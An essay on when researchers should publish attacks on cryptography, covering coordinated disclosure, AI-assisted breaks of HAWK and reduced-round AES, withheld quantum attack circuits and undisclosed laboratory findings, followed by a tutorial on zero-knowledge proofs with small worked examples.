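The argument that criminals already know what a publication would reveal is older than computers. In 1851 Alfred Hobbs, an American locksmith, picked some of Britain's most admired locks in London, and people complained that such demonstrations taught burglars their trade. The reply, in a book published under Hobbs's name two years later, was that burglars already knew far more about their trade than any author could teach them.

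Software researchers took up the same argument in the 1990s. They had reported flaws privately to software makers, who often left them unfixed for months or years. Researchers began to publish the details, sometimes with code that exploited the flaw, on Bugtraq, a mailing list founded in 1993. This practice became known as full disclosure. Publication embarrassed the makers into acting and let administrators test and protect their own systems in the meantime.

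The records that Bilge and Dumitras studied support both sides. Keeping the flaws secret protected only the attackers who were already using them. But attacks rose steeply after disclosure, and a flaw known to a few attackers is a much smaller problem than one known to all of them.

The same text can help both sides for the same reason. Schneier (2026), in *The Intersection of Encryption and AI*, recalls learning that many cryptographers at the US National Security Agency (NSA) kept a copy of his textbook *Applied Cryptography* by their desks in the 1990s. He writes that the agency both used and feared the book because it gathered the open research in one place and made it understandable to people who weren't mathematicians.

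Coordinated disclosure is the moderate form of the argument. The finder first tells the people who can repair the flaw, and keeps the details private while they work on it, a period called the embargo. After the makers release a patch and, if possible, users have had time to install it, the finder publishes the details. Most finders also set a deadline after which they will publish with or without a patch, because otherwise a maker could delay forever.

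The usual deadlines run from about six weeks to four months. The CERT Coordination Center at Carnegie Mellon University, which passes reports between finders and makers, normally allows 45 days. Google's Project Zero, a team that looks for flaws in widely used software, allows 90. If the maker meets that deadline, Project Zero normally waits until 30 days after the patch to give details. It allows only seven days for a flaw that attackers are already using. The Zero Day Initiative, which buys reports of flaws from researchers, allows 120 days.

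The international standard ISO/IEC 29147, published in 2014 and revised in 2018, sets out how a maker should receive reports of flaws, communicate with finders and publish warnings. A companion standard, ISO/IEC 30111, covers how to investigate and repair the flaws. ISO/IEC 29147 doesn't set a single deadline, because a web service can often install a fix in an afternoon, while a medical device may need new safety tests first.

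### The attack on HAWK

In 2022, NIST asked for additional signature schemes that would resist quantum computers. On 14 May 2026, its *Nine Candidates Advance to the Third Round of the Additional Digital Signatures* listed HAWK among the nine schemes that had advanced after 18 months of evaluation. HAWK was the only one based on lattices, and its main attraction was efficiency.

Some of the work behind the attack was already public. Van Gent and Pulles (2025) had proved that an attacker who knew a suitable symmetry of HAWK's lattice could recover keys much faster, which would halve the number of bits of security. They did not supply such a symmetry, but Claude Mythos Preview found one. According to Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026), finding, developing and verifying the attack took about 60 hours and cost roughly $100,000. The researcher who supervised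 the model knew theoretical computer science but wasn't an expert in lattice cryptography, and mostly advised on project management.

Anthropic told HAWK's designers in June and published on 28 July, between four and eight weeks later, which is a fairly ordinary embargo. It also gave advance copies to the US government and partners in industry. These are its estimates of what recovering a key would cost:

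| Version | Before | After | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| HAWK-256 | 2^64 | 2^38 | about 67 million times |
| HAWK-512 | 2^150 | 2^108 | about 4 trillion times |
| HAWK-1024 | 2^288 | 2^182 | about 8 × 10^31 times |

The estimates for the two larger versions count logic gates, the elementary steps of a computation, so they aren't directly comparable with those for HAWK-256. The exponents fall by between 28% and 41%, although Anthropic describes the result as cutting HAWK's key strength in half. The size of the lattice problem that an attacker has to solve does roughly halve.

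The attack was practical only against HAWK-256, a deliberately weakened version that the designers had offered as a target. The versions meant for real use are HAWK-512 and HAWK-1024. A computer that evaluated a billion billion gates every second would still need about ten million years to evaluate 2^108 gates.

Anthropic released both the method and a program that carries it out. The Hacker News (2026) reports that the program accepts only HAWK-256 keys and is expected to take about three hours and 42 minutes on a 96-core server. It comes with two public keys that Anthropic had broken, and it can generate new ones for users to attack. It confirms a success by signing a message with the recovered key and checking the signature with NIST's reference software. The recovered key is a witness that the attack works, and anyone who doubts it can run the program to produce another.

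Restricting the code to HAWK-256 did not withhold much, because the paper also covers the larger versions. A competent programmer could presumably extend the program to them, but running it would still take too much computation. That protected the larger versions better than the restriction did.

A cryptographer independently confirmed the result within about five hours, according to Qtonic Quantum (2026), a company that sells security assessments and followed the discussion on NIST's mailing list. The Hacker News found no independent run of the key-recovery program when it looked on 29 July, so this first confirmation may have covered only the mathematics. HAWK's designers withdrew the scheme about 17 hours after the announcement. They had been able to study the attack privately for weeks, and they confirmed its central claim. Doubling the parameters would have restored the security, but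 they judged that HAWK would then no longer be competitive. NIST now lists the scheme as withdrawn.

No product depended on HAWK, so publication harmed no users, which made it an easy case. It is good evidence that open competitions catch weak schemes before anyone relies on them, but very little evidence about what to do once people rely on one. It also shows why the timing of attacks matters. Green argues that there could hardly be a better time for a powerful new way of attacking ciphers to appear, because the world is still choosing its post-quantum schemes.

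HAWK's designers knew about the flaw in June and could have withdrawn the scheme without explaining why, but the flaw might not have stayed secret. Qtonic Quantum reports that another researcher used GPT-5.6 to develop a weaker attack on HAWK by a different mathematical route, in a draft dated 17 July, eleven days before Anthropic published. An unexplained withdrawal would also have shown every specialist where to look, and the designers of related schemes would have had to find the flaw for themselves.

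### The AES result

Anthropic's second result in the same release was an attack on a shortened version of AES, the cipher that protects most stored data and internet traffic. Full AES scrambles data in at least ten rounds, and the shortened version uses seven. The attack is 200 to 800 times faster than the best earlier one, but the attacker would first have to persuade the key's owner to encrypt 2^105 messages of the attacker's choice. Green calls the result a small increment in knowledge.

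The AES attack was much harder to check than the HAWK attack because nobody can run it from start to finish. Two Anthropic researchers, who were not cryptographers by training, needed nearly a month to become confident in a method the model found in about a week. For a result like this, the full argument is almost the only evidence anyone can examine. Publishing it was also safe, even though AES is widespread, because the attack is impractical and doesn't work on the version of AES in use. Whether a system is in use therefore matters less to the safety of publishing than whether anyone can carry out the attack.

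### When the broken system is in use

Neither result was a practical attack on a system that people depend on. Anthropic acknowledges this and ends its post by asking how researchers should react if a model finds an attack with immediate real-world consequences. It leaves the answer to academia, government and industry.

Goldwasser (2026) credits the strength of modern cryptography largely to decades of open research and hostile scrutiny. Shafi Goldwasser, a Turing Award winner and co-inventor of zero-knowledge proofs, published the essay, *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography*, in Fortune on 4 December 2026, two days after US authorities disclosed that AI companies had reported weaknesses in some encryption now in use. She would welcome new attacks, including those in Anthropic's November lattice papers, rather than fear them. She argues that confidence should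 come from systems that withstand scrutiny and change in response to discoveries, not from an absence of attacks.

But Goldwasser does not ask for everything to appear at once. She calls responsible disclosure essential for discoveries that could threaten deployed systems, particularly when people need time to assess and repair them. Her sharper claim is that caution about disclosing a discovery is different from slowing down the research that leads to it. She rejects the second because nobody can assume that mathematical discoveries will stay within one country or a handful of AI laboratories. (Goldwasser co-founded Duality Technologies, which sells encryption products, and so has a commercial interest in public confidence in cryptography.)

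The same premise limits what an embargo can achieve. If a rival laboratory is eleven days behind, as may have been the case with HAWK, a three-month embargo mostly keeps the result from people who are not looking for it. Those people include many attackers, but perhaps not the most capable ones.

Replacing a cipher can take much longer than three months. Coordinated disclosure works best when one maker can repair a flaw and send the repair to everybody, but a widely used cipher is built into the products of thousands of companies. *notes on the anthropic cryptographic blogpost* predicts that sufficiently capable AI will help attackers of cryptography more than defenders, and observes that companies migrate slowly and will have to replace many devices physically. Midnight Blue withheld its TETRA findings for about a year and a half, which was still a short time to update or replace radios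 across many countries. Many organisations would also first have to find out where they use the broken cipher, according to Qtonic Quantum, which sells help with this as its first service.

In these circumstances, the argument for openness supports telling users promptly that a system is weak, since they would otherwise go on trusting it. It supports publishing the method straight away much less, because readers who speed up an attack, as they did with SIKE, now harm users. Designers of replacement systems do need the method, or they may repeat the mistake, but they are few enough to tell privately.

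A warning without details does harm too, because people fill the gap with rumours. In *AI Makes Breakthroughs in Cryptography*, Zvi Mowshowitz quotes Elliot Glazer's complaint that the weeks of secrecy before the November lattice papers caused unnecessary panic. Knodel thinks the commentators should have waited patiently for the disclosure. Glazer has the stronger argument about the lattice papers, since their attack threatened nobody and earlier publication would have ended the speculation. But outsiders couldn't have known that at the time, and people with a truly dangerous result would have had to act in much the same way.

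Waiting to publish an attack until users have moved to a new cipher doesn't remove all the danger. Spies can record encrypted messages today and read them once a method appears, so publishing an attack on an encryption scheme also exposes messages they have already recorded, which nobody can re-encrypt. An embargo that protected those messages would have to last as long as their contents were sensitive, which may be decades for medical records or diplomatic cables. This is less of a problem for signature schemes like HAWK, because a forged signature is of little use once devices have stopped accepting the scheme.

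## The case for withholding the proof

Under coordinated disclosure, the finder is expected to publish the details eventually, usually within months. Some researchers now argue that certain results should stay private for years, or perhaps permanently. They mostly accept that open criticism makes ciphers stronger, but they worry about attacks on ciphers that people already depend on and can't quickly replace.

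### Publication cannot be undone

A researcher who withholds a proof can still publish it later, but can't take it back after publishing because readers will have copied it. Economists use the term "option value" for the extra value of keeping a choice open when people don't know whether a step will do good or harm but expect to learn more soon.

Suppose, with made-up numbers, that publishing an attack is equally likely to do 10 units of net good, by speeding up repairs, or 8 units of net harm, by helping criminals. Publishing now is worth 1 unit on average. A researcher who waits until it is clear which would happen will publish only in the good case, which is worth 5 units on average. Waiting is better unless the delay itself does more than 4 units of harm. In the meantime, the researcher might find out how many systems use the cipher, or how far their owners have got with replacing it.

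This reasoning fails if the researcher learns nothing by waiting. Delay can also do irreversible harm because spies will keep recording messages, but an early warning that omits the attack would prevent much of that harm.

A mathematical attack is also unusually easy to pass on. Someone with the plans for a nuclear weapon still needs fissile material and a factory, whereas an efficient enough attack needs only an ordinary computer.

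Replacing a cipher is slow by comparison. American and British authorities want organisations to complete the move to post-quantum cryptography by the start of 2031, according to WSOC-TV's *Tech companies back US call to upgrade digital security systems*. The period from December 2026 to then is about 16 times as long as Project Zero's 90-day deadline.

The danger of premature publication grows with the number of people who hold the result. Bostrom, Thomas Douglas and Anders Sandberg named this problem the unilateralist's curse in a 2016 paper. If any holder can publish alone, the result comes out as soon as the most optimistic one decides it is safe. If five holders judge independently and each has a 10% chance of wrongly deciding to publish, the chance that at least one does is 41%. Holders can reduce this risk by agreeing to consult one another before publishing.

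### Flaws that are hard to fix

The most detailed recent argument for withholding comes from researchers at Google and their collaborators. In March 2026, they announced a way to break elliptic-curve cryptography on a quantum computer with fewer computing resources than earlier methods. *Securing Elliptic Curve Cryptocurrencies against Quantum Vulnerabilities* (Babbush, Zalcman and colleagues, 2026) gives the resources the attack needs but withholds the circuits, the detailed sequences of operations the computer would run. Members of the same team had previously published their full circuits for breaking RSA.

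Babbush and colleagues argue that withholding the circuits is consistent with existing practice in coordinated disclosure. Ordinary software embargoes last a few months, but finders often defer publication when a flaw is hard to fix, for example because it lies in hardware or requires revising a technical standard. Babbush and colleagues cite the CERT Coordination Center's policy on this point. The weakness of elliptic curves against quantum computers is certainly hard to fix.

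Cryptocurrencies, the main subject of their paper, are an extreme example. Bitcoin uses elliptic-curve signatures to establish who may spend a coin, and its users would have to agree on a replacement. Post-quantum signatures need more computing resources, and Bitcoin users have fought bitterly over resources before. A thief needs to forge only one signature to take someone's coins, and no bank can reverse the payment. Up to 2.3 million bitcoins are both vulnerable and dormant, and many of their owners can't move them to a safer scheme because they have lost their keys.

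The dormant coins also expose a weakness in the argument. If publication has to wait until every vulnerable coin is safe, it will never happen. Deferring publication is different from abandoning it, but Babbush and colleagues' reasoning doesn't establish when the deferral should end.

*The French have the Quantum Circuits* (Gidney, 2026) gives an insider's account of the decision. Craig Gidney, one of the paper's authors, had found a way to cut the resources needed for the attack tenfold. He expected to publish it, as he had published similar work, but met objections. He does not think that a quantum computer able to break today's ciphers is likely within a few years, but he puts the chance above 10%. He writes that a chance that large is decisive for people responsible for security. If such a machine did come early, some companies, especially hardware makers, would not have replaced their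 ciphers in time, and published circuits might help attackers more than defenders.

Nobody had a quantum computer large enough to run the circuits in 2026. But if the team had published them, they would still be available to the first criminal or government that got access to such a computer.

Babbush and colleagues thought it essential to publish the resources the attack needs, however. People who overestimate these will think they have a safety margin and put off replacing their ciphers. The figures can also show which precautions will work. The team estimates that the attack needs fewer than 500,000 physical qubits (the basic units of a quantum computer), nearly 20 times fewer than an earlier estimate. A machine with fast components could prepare in advance and then find a private key about nine minutes after receiving the public one. Bitcoin takes ten minutes on average to record a payment,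 so a thief might be able to hijack a payment in progress. On slower kinds of machine that would probably be impossible at first, and bitcoin owners could protect themselves for a while by not exposing their public keys until they spend. Owners couldn't have worked this out from an announcement that said only that the attack needed fewer resources than before.

A cryptocurrency's value depends partly on public confidence, and Babbush and colleagues note that a baseless estimate could itself amount to an attack on the currency. They therefore backed their figures with a zero-knowledge proof. Some of them disclose that they own cryptocurrency. In *Safeguarding cryptocurrency by disclosing quantum vulnerabilities responsibly*, Babbush and Neven (2026) add that they consulted the US government before publishing, and they urge other teams to adopt the same model.

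### Scott Aaronson's changes of mind

Scott Aaronson, a quantum computing researcher at the University of Texas at Austin, has wavered publicly on this question. On 21 December 2025, in a blog entry that appears below *My Christmas gift* (2025), he recalled two episodes from nuclear physics. In February 1939, Otto Frisch and Lise Meitner published an explanation of nuclear fission in *Nature*. In March 1940, Frisch and Rudolf Peierls estimated how much uranium-235 a bomb would need and reported the result only through military channels. Aaronson predicted that people who estimate the resources needed to break real ciphers would also stop publishing at some point, and said that point might already have passed.

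Babbush and colleagues describe this entry as advocating total non-disclosure, but Aaronson predicted secrecy in it and did not recommend it. His comparison also doesn't match what Google did, because Frisch and Peierls kept their estimate secret, while Babbush and colleagues published theirs and kept the design secret.

Early in 2026 a group in Sydney estimated that fewer than 100,000 physical qubits could break a 2,048-bit RSA key. Aaronson wondered on Facebook whether researchers should still publish such work. The cryptographer Nadia Heninger replied that her field had debated the question for decades and strongly favoured publication after a waiting period, often 90 days. In *On reducing the cost of breaking RSA-2048 to 100,000 physical qubits*, Aaronson wrote that her arguments had moved him towards thinking that groups with further improvements should probably disclose them. Hackers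 might benefit, but the world would get a clear warning to replace its encryption.

Google's announcement reminded Aaronson of Frisch and Peierls again. In *Quantum computing bombshells that are not April Fools*, posted on 1 April, he reported that the cryptographers and security experts he most respects had again favored publishing. They said that if publishing terrified people who were still using vulnerable systems, perhaps it needed to. Aaronson did not settle the question in that post, but he doubted that hiding the circuits would help much, because other groups who knew that smaller circuits existed might soon find them.

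In *Will you heed my warnings NOW?* (29 April 2026), he advised people to start replacing vulnerable encryption at once, which both camps accept. Hardware experts he trusts had told him that a quantum computer able to break it should be possible by around 2029.

Heninger acknowledged that a full break of RSA would have unusually high stakes, but she did not think this changed the basic principles. Babbush and colleagues consider repair time the important difference. Designers can withdraw a scheme like HAWK and makers can patch a product, so experience with these is weaker evidence about a cipher that will take years to replace.

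### What OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed

Infobae's *Científico cree casi seguro que laboratorios de IA guardan hallazgos* (2026) reports what Aaronson wrote in November about secrets kept by AI laboratories. On 24 November he mentioned many rumours that one or both of the leading laboratories could factor large numbers quickly. He later added that these were only rumours, and that what he considered almost certain fell far short of fast factoring. On 25 November he wrote that he was virtually certain the laboratories had results that would break some cryptography in use, but he did not know what the results were. Two days later he said the laboratories would soon publish an important theoretical result that put no deployed system in imminent danger. He still took the rumours of more dangerous findings seriously, though he had no specific information about them.

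Anthropic's lattice papers appeared on 30 November and were mostly of theoretical interest. On 5 December, OpenAI and Anthropic confirmed in a joint statement that they had found something else. The table lists what they disclosed and what they left unstated.

| Subject | Stated | Left unstated |
|---|---|---|
| Location | In the mathematics behind some of the cryptography that protects the internet, but not in NIST's post-quantum standards | The names of the ciphers and the key sizes |
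| Danger | No immediate threat to the public | The cost of an attack, when it might become practical, and whether it needs a quantum computer |
| Discovery | Researchers at each company made separate findings in recent months while testing unreleased models | The exact dates, and whether both companies found the same weaknesses |
| Reporting | Both companies promptly told the US government and consulted it on what to disclose and when | When they did so, and who else has seen the details |
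| Evidence | None beyond the companies' word | Whether they have a formal proof or a working demonstration, and who has checked it |
| Publication | No release of methods or exact discovery timelines | Any date or condition for a later release |

The companies did not define "immediate threat". The phrase would fit both an attack that needs another decade of research and one that a wealthy government might be able to afford in a year or two. They did explain that the post-quantum standards rest on different mathematics, which implies that the weaknesses are in the older systems those standards replace.

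They also wrote that they had restricted access to the findings. ČT24's *OpenAI a Anthropic zrychlí zavádění pojistek před zneužitím svých systémů AI* cites the news site Axios's view that they were trying to ease fears about encryption. Axios said the difficulty was how to warn the public without causing panic or helping attackers.

The companies were less willing to restrict their research. Khaleej Times' *Anthropic, OpenAI find cryptography 'weaknesses' but rule out immediate threat* (2026) cites a New York Times report that the NSA had asked both of them to suspend work on cryptography. HeadTopics' *NSA asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause AI cryptography research* summarises a Financial Times account in which the agency wanted them to confine the work to small teams that coordinate closely with the NSA. The agency did not immediately respond to questions about the request. OpenAI and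 Anthropic cited Goldwasser's argument against slowing research, which also implies that their own secrecy can only help temporarily.

### Claims that outsiders cannot check

Readers of the joint statement have to take the companies' word for it. Ollie Whitehouse, the chief technology officer of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, said publicly that there had been a discovery and that it was "valid", HeadTopics reports. That is useful support, but he gave no evidence, and his agency works closely with the NSA.

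The laboratories' record is only limited evidence that a withheld proof is correct. Infobae reports that Aaronson presumes the laboratories' proofs are correct unless he hears otherwise, because they release Lean certificates for them. That is a good reason to believe the proofs they publish. But if a laboratory withholds a proof, outsiders can't run the checker or see whether the theorem it verified matches the public claim.

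A defender of withholding can reply that users need to know very little. A hospital can decide to replace a cipher without knowing how to break it. If the claim turned out to be false, the hospital would only have hurried a change it had to make anyway. The reply is strong for RSA and elliptic curves, because quantum computers threaten both. It would be much weaker for a secret attack on the post-quantum standards, since a false alarm could drive users away from sound encryption with nothing better to move to.

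Mowshowitz argues that critics of secrecy also read too much into the harmless lattice papers, wrongly assuming that nothing else was going on. The joint statement showed otherwise within a week, though outsiders could not have known beforehand.

The Cryptography Incident Review Group asked for something between silence and full publication. In its statement on the lattice papers, which Mowshowitz quotes, it urged AI laboratories to share what they had tried, which systems had resisted attack and how much effort they had put into each. Users could learn from reports of failed attacks which ciphers deserve more confidence, and the reports would give criminals little help. But a complete list of the ciphers that resisted would also reveal which ones didn't.

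### Who benefits from the secret

Withholding a result gives the people who have it an advantage. Sabah's *NSA'dan OpenAI ve Anthropic'e şifreleme molası talebi* (2026) reports that technology companies including Apple, Amazon, Microsoft, Google, Cloudflare and Oracle received briefings and asked the government for more detail. OpenAI and Anthropic now plan to replace their own vulnerable encryption by mid-2027, several years earlier than they had planned. Cloudflare moved its deadline from 2029 to 2027, citing new information. These dates are more than three years ahead of the official target. A bank or hospital that wasn't briefed can see the best-informed companies hurrying but can't judge whether it faces the same danger.

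Governments present a greater problem. The NSA protects American communications and also intercepts foreign ones. If a company reports a weakness to get the agency's help fixing it, the agency could use it to read other countries' messages until it is fixed. No public evidence shows that the NSA has done so with these findings, but it has valued this kind of advantage before. In the 1970s IBM's designers discovered a powerful way of attacking ciphers, now called differential cryptanalysis, and kept it secret after discussions with the NSA. One of them, Don Coppersmith, explained in 1994 that disclosure would have weakened America's competitive advantage in cryptography.

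Mowshowitz partly answers this in *AI #197*, warning that some of AI's unexpected capabilities may have terrifying consequences, especially if American firms' closed models did not have a large lead. On this view, someone will find these attacks first, and a company that reports them is better than a hostile government that uses them. That is a reason to want careful companies to lead, but it doesn't justify letting them keep the results indefinitely, and it won't reassure people in countries that the NSA spies on.

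Publication would also leave some users more exposed than others. Everybody would learn of the attack on the same day, but a large technology company might replace its ciphers within months while a small hospital waited years for its suppliers to do so. Defenders of withholding can therefore argue that immediate publication would hurt weaker users most. The argument holds only if the people with the secret use the delay to help those users and don't use the attack themselves.

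### Theft and leaks

A secret can also leak. The NSA kept a working exploit for Microsoft Windows, known as EternalBlue, until somebody obtained it, and a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers published it in April 2017. Attackers used it the following month to spread the WannaCry ransomware, which hit more than 200,000 computers, although Microsoft had released a patch in March. A stolen attack on a cipher could be worse. No patch would be ready, and a careful thief would not announce the theft, so defenders would believe they still had time.

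AI companies have had security failures of their own. Mowshowitz's *AI #192* reports that security testers got into Anthropic's internal messaging system in October 2026 through flaws in third-party software. *AI #190* reports that in the same month OpenAI caught an employee allegedly planting a listening device. The employee has pleaded not guilty. No report connects either incident with a cryptographic result.

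People who receive an authorised briefing can leak too. Mowshowitz records that Charles Hoskinson, a cryptocurrency entrepreneur who said he had been briefed on Anthropic's lattice work, posted a hash of the main paper's title on 29 November. He had not added random text to the title before hashing it, so anyone who guessed the title could check the guess against the hash. The title was public by the next morning, but the leak did little harm because Anthropic released the paper that evening.

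Gidney also warns that criminals and spies could threaten anyone who announces a secret attack, even with a perfect zero-knowledge proof, to get the details. He found that protecting his team's circuits would have meant withholding another paper as well, because the circuits used a multiplication technique that the team had already described in that paper, which was about a different quantum algorithm. Gidney now thinks that researchers should publish openly.

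A withheld proof could be stolen, but theft would expose the attack to one party or a few, while publication would expose it to everyone. A written proof is also small enough to keep offline and can be shown to very few people. But these precautions don't protect a result found by an AI model, because someone who steals the model or gets it to repeat the work may be able to recover the proof. OpenAI and Anthropic say they have tightened security around their most capable models. They are also strengthening the safeguards that stop their commercial and internal models from helping to develop new attacks on widely used ciphers.

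### Withholding only part of a result

A finder who rejects immediate publication can still release a lot of information. Babbush and colleagues withheld only the method, so users learned that an attack requiring fewer computing resources existed and how much it would require. Users can plan a replacement with that information, though the finder would still have to brief the designers of other schemes privately.

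Another option is to publish the general idea but withhold the specific values or settings that make an attack practical. Lu, for example, could have confirmed that the number field sieve had factored RSA-260 but withheld the engineering that made it more efficient. Other researchers could then examine the idea and look for similar weaknesses elsewhere.

How long withholding a proof protects anyone depends on how hard the missing values are to find. For HAWK, readers could learn from van Gent and Pulles's theorem what kind of symmetry to look for, and Claude Mythos Preview found one the following year.

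A finder can also withhold everything until a set date. This limits how long the holders keep their advantage and gives everyone else a deadline for replacing the cipher. The official target of 2031 would be a natural choice for older public-key systems, although some users will miss it and the owners of lost bitcoins can't meet it. The finder could promise to publish sooner if someone else released the attack or criminals began to use it, since secrecy would then protect few people besides the attackers. If the finder published a commitment to the full text at the start, readers could later confirm that they had received the original. The promise would still mean little if the finder could keep postponing the date without explanation. OpenAI and Anthropic have not announced a date.

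## How a proof can be checked without being shown

When OpenAI and Anthropic announced that they had found weaknesses in widely used cryptography, outsiders had to take the companies' word for it. Someone everybody trusted could have read the findings and reported only whether they were correct. When no such person exists, a zero-knowledge proof can serve the same purpose. In *The Knowledge Complexity of Interactive Proof Systems*, Goldwasser, Micali and Rackoff (1989; first version presented in 1985) considered protocols that would be secure if an angel told the verifier whether the prover was being truthful. They wanted zero-knowledge proofs to be able to replace the angel.

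### Proof by questioning

An ordinary proof is a text, so a verifier who has read it can also use it. Goldwasser and colleagues replaced the text with a conversation in which the verifier asks random questions. The prover can answer all of them if the claim is true, but otherwise has to guess and will almost certainly make a mistake.

Their first example comes from the arithmetic of remainders. A number y is a square modulo x if some z² leaves remainder y when divided by x. When x is the product of two large secret primes, as in an RSA key, nobody knows an efficient general way to tell squares from non-squares without the primes. A prover who knows the primes could show that y is not a square by publishing them, but that would reveal the private key.

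In the conversation, the verifier secretly tosses a coin and picks a random number z. On heads they send the remainder of z², and on tails the remainder of y × z². The prover has to say which way the coin fell. If y is not a square, then z² is a square and y × z² isn't, so a prover who can recognise squares is always right. If y is a square, the verifier sends a random square either way, so the prover can only guess and is right half the time. A prover making a false claim has about a one in a million chance of answering correctly in all of 20 rounds.

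This conversation is complete, meaning that an honest prover with a true statement convinces the verifier. It is also sound, meaning that a dishonest prover, however powerful, has only a negligible chance of convincing the verifier of a false statement. The verifier therefore needs to trust only their own coin tosses, not the prover.

### What "learns nothing more" means

It is harder to define what it means for the verifier to learn nothing except that the statement is true. Goldwasser and colleagues require that whatever the verifier sees is something "the verifier could have computed for himself". A definition that instead listed what must stay secret, such as the primes, might omit a hint that makes them much easier to find.

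In the example, a verifier who follows the rules already knows every correct answer, because they tossed the coin. They could write out a whole conversation alone, and it would look just like a real one. A program that does this is called a simulator. It must be efficient, and it receives the statement but not the prover's secret. If no efficient test can distinguish the simulator's conversations from real ones, the verifier can work out nothing from a real conversation that they couldn't work out from a simulated one. Talking to the prover therefore gives them only confidence that the statement is true.

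But a verifier may break the rules. If a verifier skips the coin toss and sends 42, the prover's answer reveals whether 42 is a square modulo x. The verifier may have had no other way to find this out, and no known simulator can supply the answer. The full definition of zero knowledge therefore requires a simulator for every efficient verifier strategy, including dishonest ones. Goldwasser and colleagues fixed their example by making the verifier first show that it had followed the rules in constructing its number.

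Anyone who demonstrates a dangerous method risks causing the harm it makes possible. If a company tried to prove it could factor large numbers by factoring whatever numbers people sent, it would soon be breaking cryptographic keys for strangers.

### Schnorr's protocol in small numbers

The German mathematician Claus Schnorr published a simpler protocol in 1989, and many digital signature schemes derive from it. The prover convinces the verifier that the prover knows a secret exponent. In the following example, every number except the exponents stands for its remainder when divided by 23.

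The public base is 2. When its powers are divided by 23, the remainders repeat every 11 steps, because 2^11 = 2,048 = 89 × 23 + 1, so only an exponent's remainder on division by 11 matters. The prover's secret is x = 7, and the public value is y = 13, the remainder when 2^7 = 128 is divided by 23. With numbers hundreds of digits long, nobody knows a practical way to recover x from y on an ordinary computer.

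1. The prover picks a random exponent, 4, and sends the commitment 2^4 = 16. This fixes the exponent before the prover sees the verifier's question.
2. The verifier picks a random challenge from 0 to 10, in this case 3.
3. The prover computes 4 + 3 × 7 = 25 and sends its remainder on division by 11, which is 3.
4. The verifier checks that 2 raised to the response equals the commitment times y raised to the challenge. The left side is 2^3 = 8. On the right, 13^3 leaves remainder 12, and 16 × 12 = 192 leaves remainder 8. Both sides equal 8, so the verifier accepts.

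The check works because 2^(4 + 3 × 7) is the same as 2^4 × (2^7)^3. The response doesn't reveal the 7, because the prover has added a random number that the verifier doesn't know.

To see why a prover who passes must know the secret, suppose the verifier had sent 5 instead. The response would have been 4 + 5 × 7 = 39, which leaves remainder 6 on division by 11. Raising the challenge by 2 therefore raises the response by 3, so 2x must leave remainder 3, and x must be 7. Anyone who can answer two different challenges to the same commitment can find the secret this way. A prover who can't find it can prepare for only one challenge, and will pass with probability 1 in 11. Practical versions have so many possible challenges that a guess will almost never succeed. A prover must never use a random exponent twice, because a verifier who saw both responses could compute the secret in the same way.

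A simulator produces a convincing transcript without the 7 by working backwards. It chooses the challenge 2 and the response 5, then looks for a commitment that makes the check pass. The left side is 2^5 = 32, which leaves remainder 9. On the right, 13^2 = 169 leaves remainder 8, so the commitment times 8 has to leave remainder 9. The commitment 4 works, since 4 × 8 = 32, so the transcript is 4, 2, 5.

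A real prover would have produced this transcript after picking the random exponent 2, since 2^2 = 4 and 2 + 2 × 7 = 16, which leaves remainder 5 when divided by 11. The check accepts 121 transcripts, and each is as likely to come from a real conversation as from the simulator, so no test can distinguish the two sources. A live conversation is convincing because the prover has to send the commitment before learning the challenge, and a written transcript can't prove that this happened.

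This simulation assumes an honest verifier, who picks the challenge at random. A dishonest verifier might calculate the challenge from the commitment. The simulator fixes its challenge before producing the commitment, so the two challenges would match only by luck. With 11 possible challenges the simulator could retry until they matched, but with 2^128 it would never finish. The argument above therefore doesn't rule out a dishonest verifier extracting the secret, though it doesn't show that one can. The small numbers in this example give no security in any case, because anybody can find the secret exponent, 7, by trying all eleven.

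### From a secret number to a secret proof

Schnorr's protocol handles one kind of statement. In *Proofs that Yield Nothing But Their Validity*, Goldreich, Micali and Wigderson used a puzzle about colouring networks to build a method that covers a very wide range of statements.

McConnell and colleagues' certifying program sorted the points of a network into two groups so that every link joined points from different groups. Nobody knows an efficient way to do this in general with three groups, or colours. Suppose a prover has a valid three-colouring and wants to keep it secret. The prover shuffles the three colours at random, perhaps turning all the red points blue, and locks each point's colour in its own box. The verifier names one link, and the prover opens the boxes at its two ends. If the colours differ, they repeat the process with a fresh shuffle.

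In each round, the verifier sees only two different colours, chosen at random, which it could have picked itself. But if the network has no valid colouring, at least one link must join two points of the same colour, so with m links the verifier catches the prover in each round with probability at least 1/m. Goldreich and colleagues repeat the procedure m² times. For a network of 100 links, a false claim goes undetected through all 10,000 rounds with probability below 10^−43.

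On a computer, commitments replace the boxes. The method therefore assumes that secure encryption is possible, which is true if there are one-way functions, functions that are easy to compute but hard to reverse. Cryptographers have many candidates but can't prove that any of them is one-way.

The three-colour problem is useful because many other problems translate into it. Given any statement whose certificates a checker can verify quickly, a computer can construct a network that has a valid colouring exactly when the statement has a certificate, and can turn the certificate into the colouring. Computer scientists call this class of statements NP, and Goldreich and colleagues' theorem covers all of it.

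Formal proofs belong to this class. Checking one is a mechanical computation, and its running time depends on the proof's length, not on how hard the proof was to find. So the proof itself is a quickly checkable certificate for the statement "this theorem has a formal proof of at most L symbols".

Manuel Blum, a computer scientist at Berkeley, explained the consequence to the International Congress of Mathematicians in 1986. *How to Prove a Theorem So No One Else Can Claim It* (Blum, 1987) shows that a prover can convert any proof in a standard logical system into a zero-knowledge proof. This convinces the verifier that a proof of length at most L exists and that the prover knows one. Blum's example was Fermat's Last Theorem, which nobody had yet proved.

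Blum also gave a more efficient protocol than the colouring one. The secret is a loop that passes through every point of a public network exactly once. In each round, the prover secretly shuffles the points' names and locks the result in boxes. Each name has a box, and each pair of points has a box recording whether a link joins them. The verifier then asks the prover to open either every box, to check that they contain the right network, or only the boxes for the loop's links, to check that those links exist and form a loop through every point.

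A prover who doesn't have a loop can prepare for either request but not both, so the verifier catches them half the time. After thirty rounds, their chance of passing every check is about one in a billion, however many links the network has. Neither answer helps the verifier find the loop, because opening everything shows only the public network with its names shuffled, and opening the loop shows only a circuit through points whose names are still hidden.

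This protocol is zero-knowledge even against dishonest verifiers. The simulator guesses which request the verifier will make and fills the boxes to match. If the guess is wrong, it restarts the round. The verifier can't see into the boxes, so its request can't depend on the guess, and the simulator needs about two attempts per round on average. Schnorr's simulator can't do this because it would have to guess one challenge out of a vast number.

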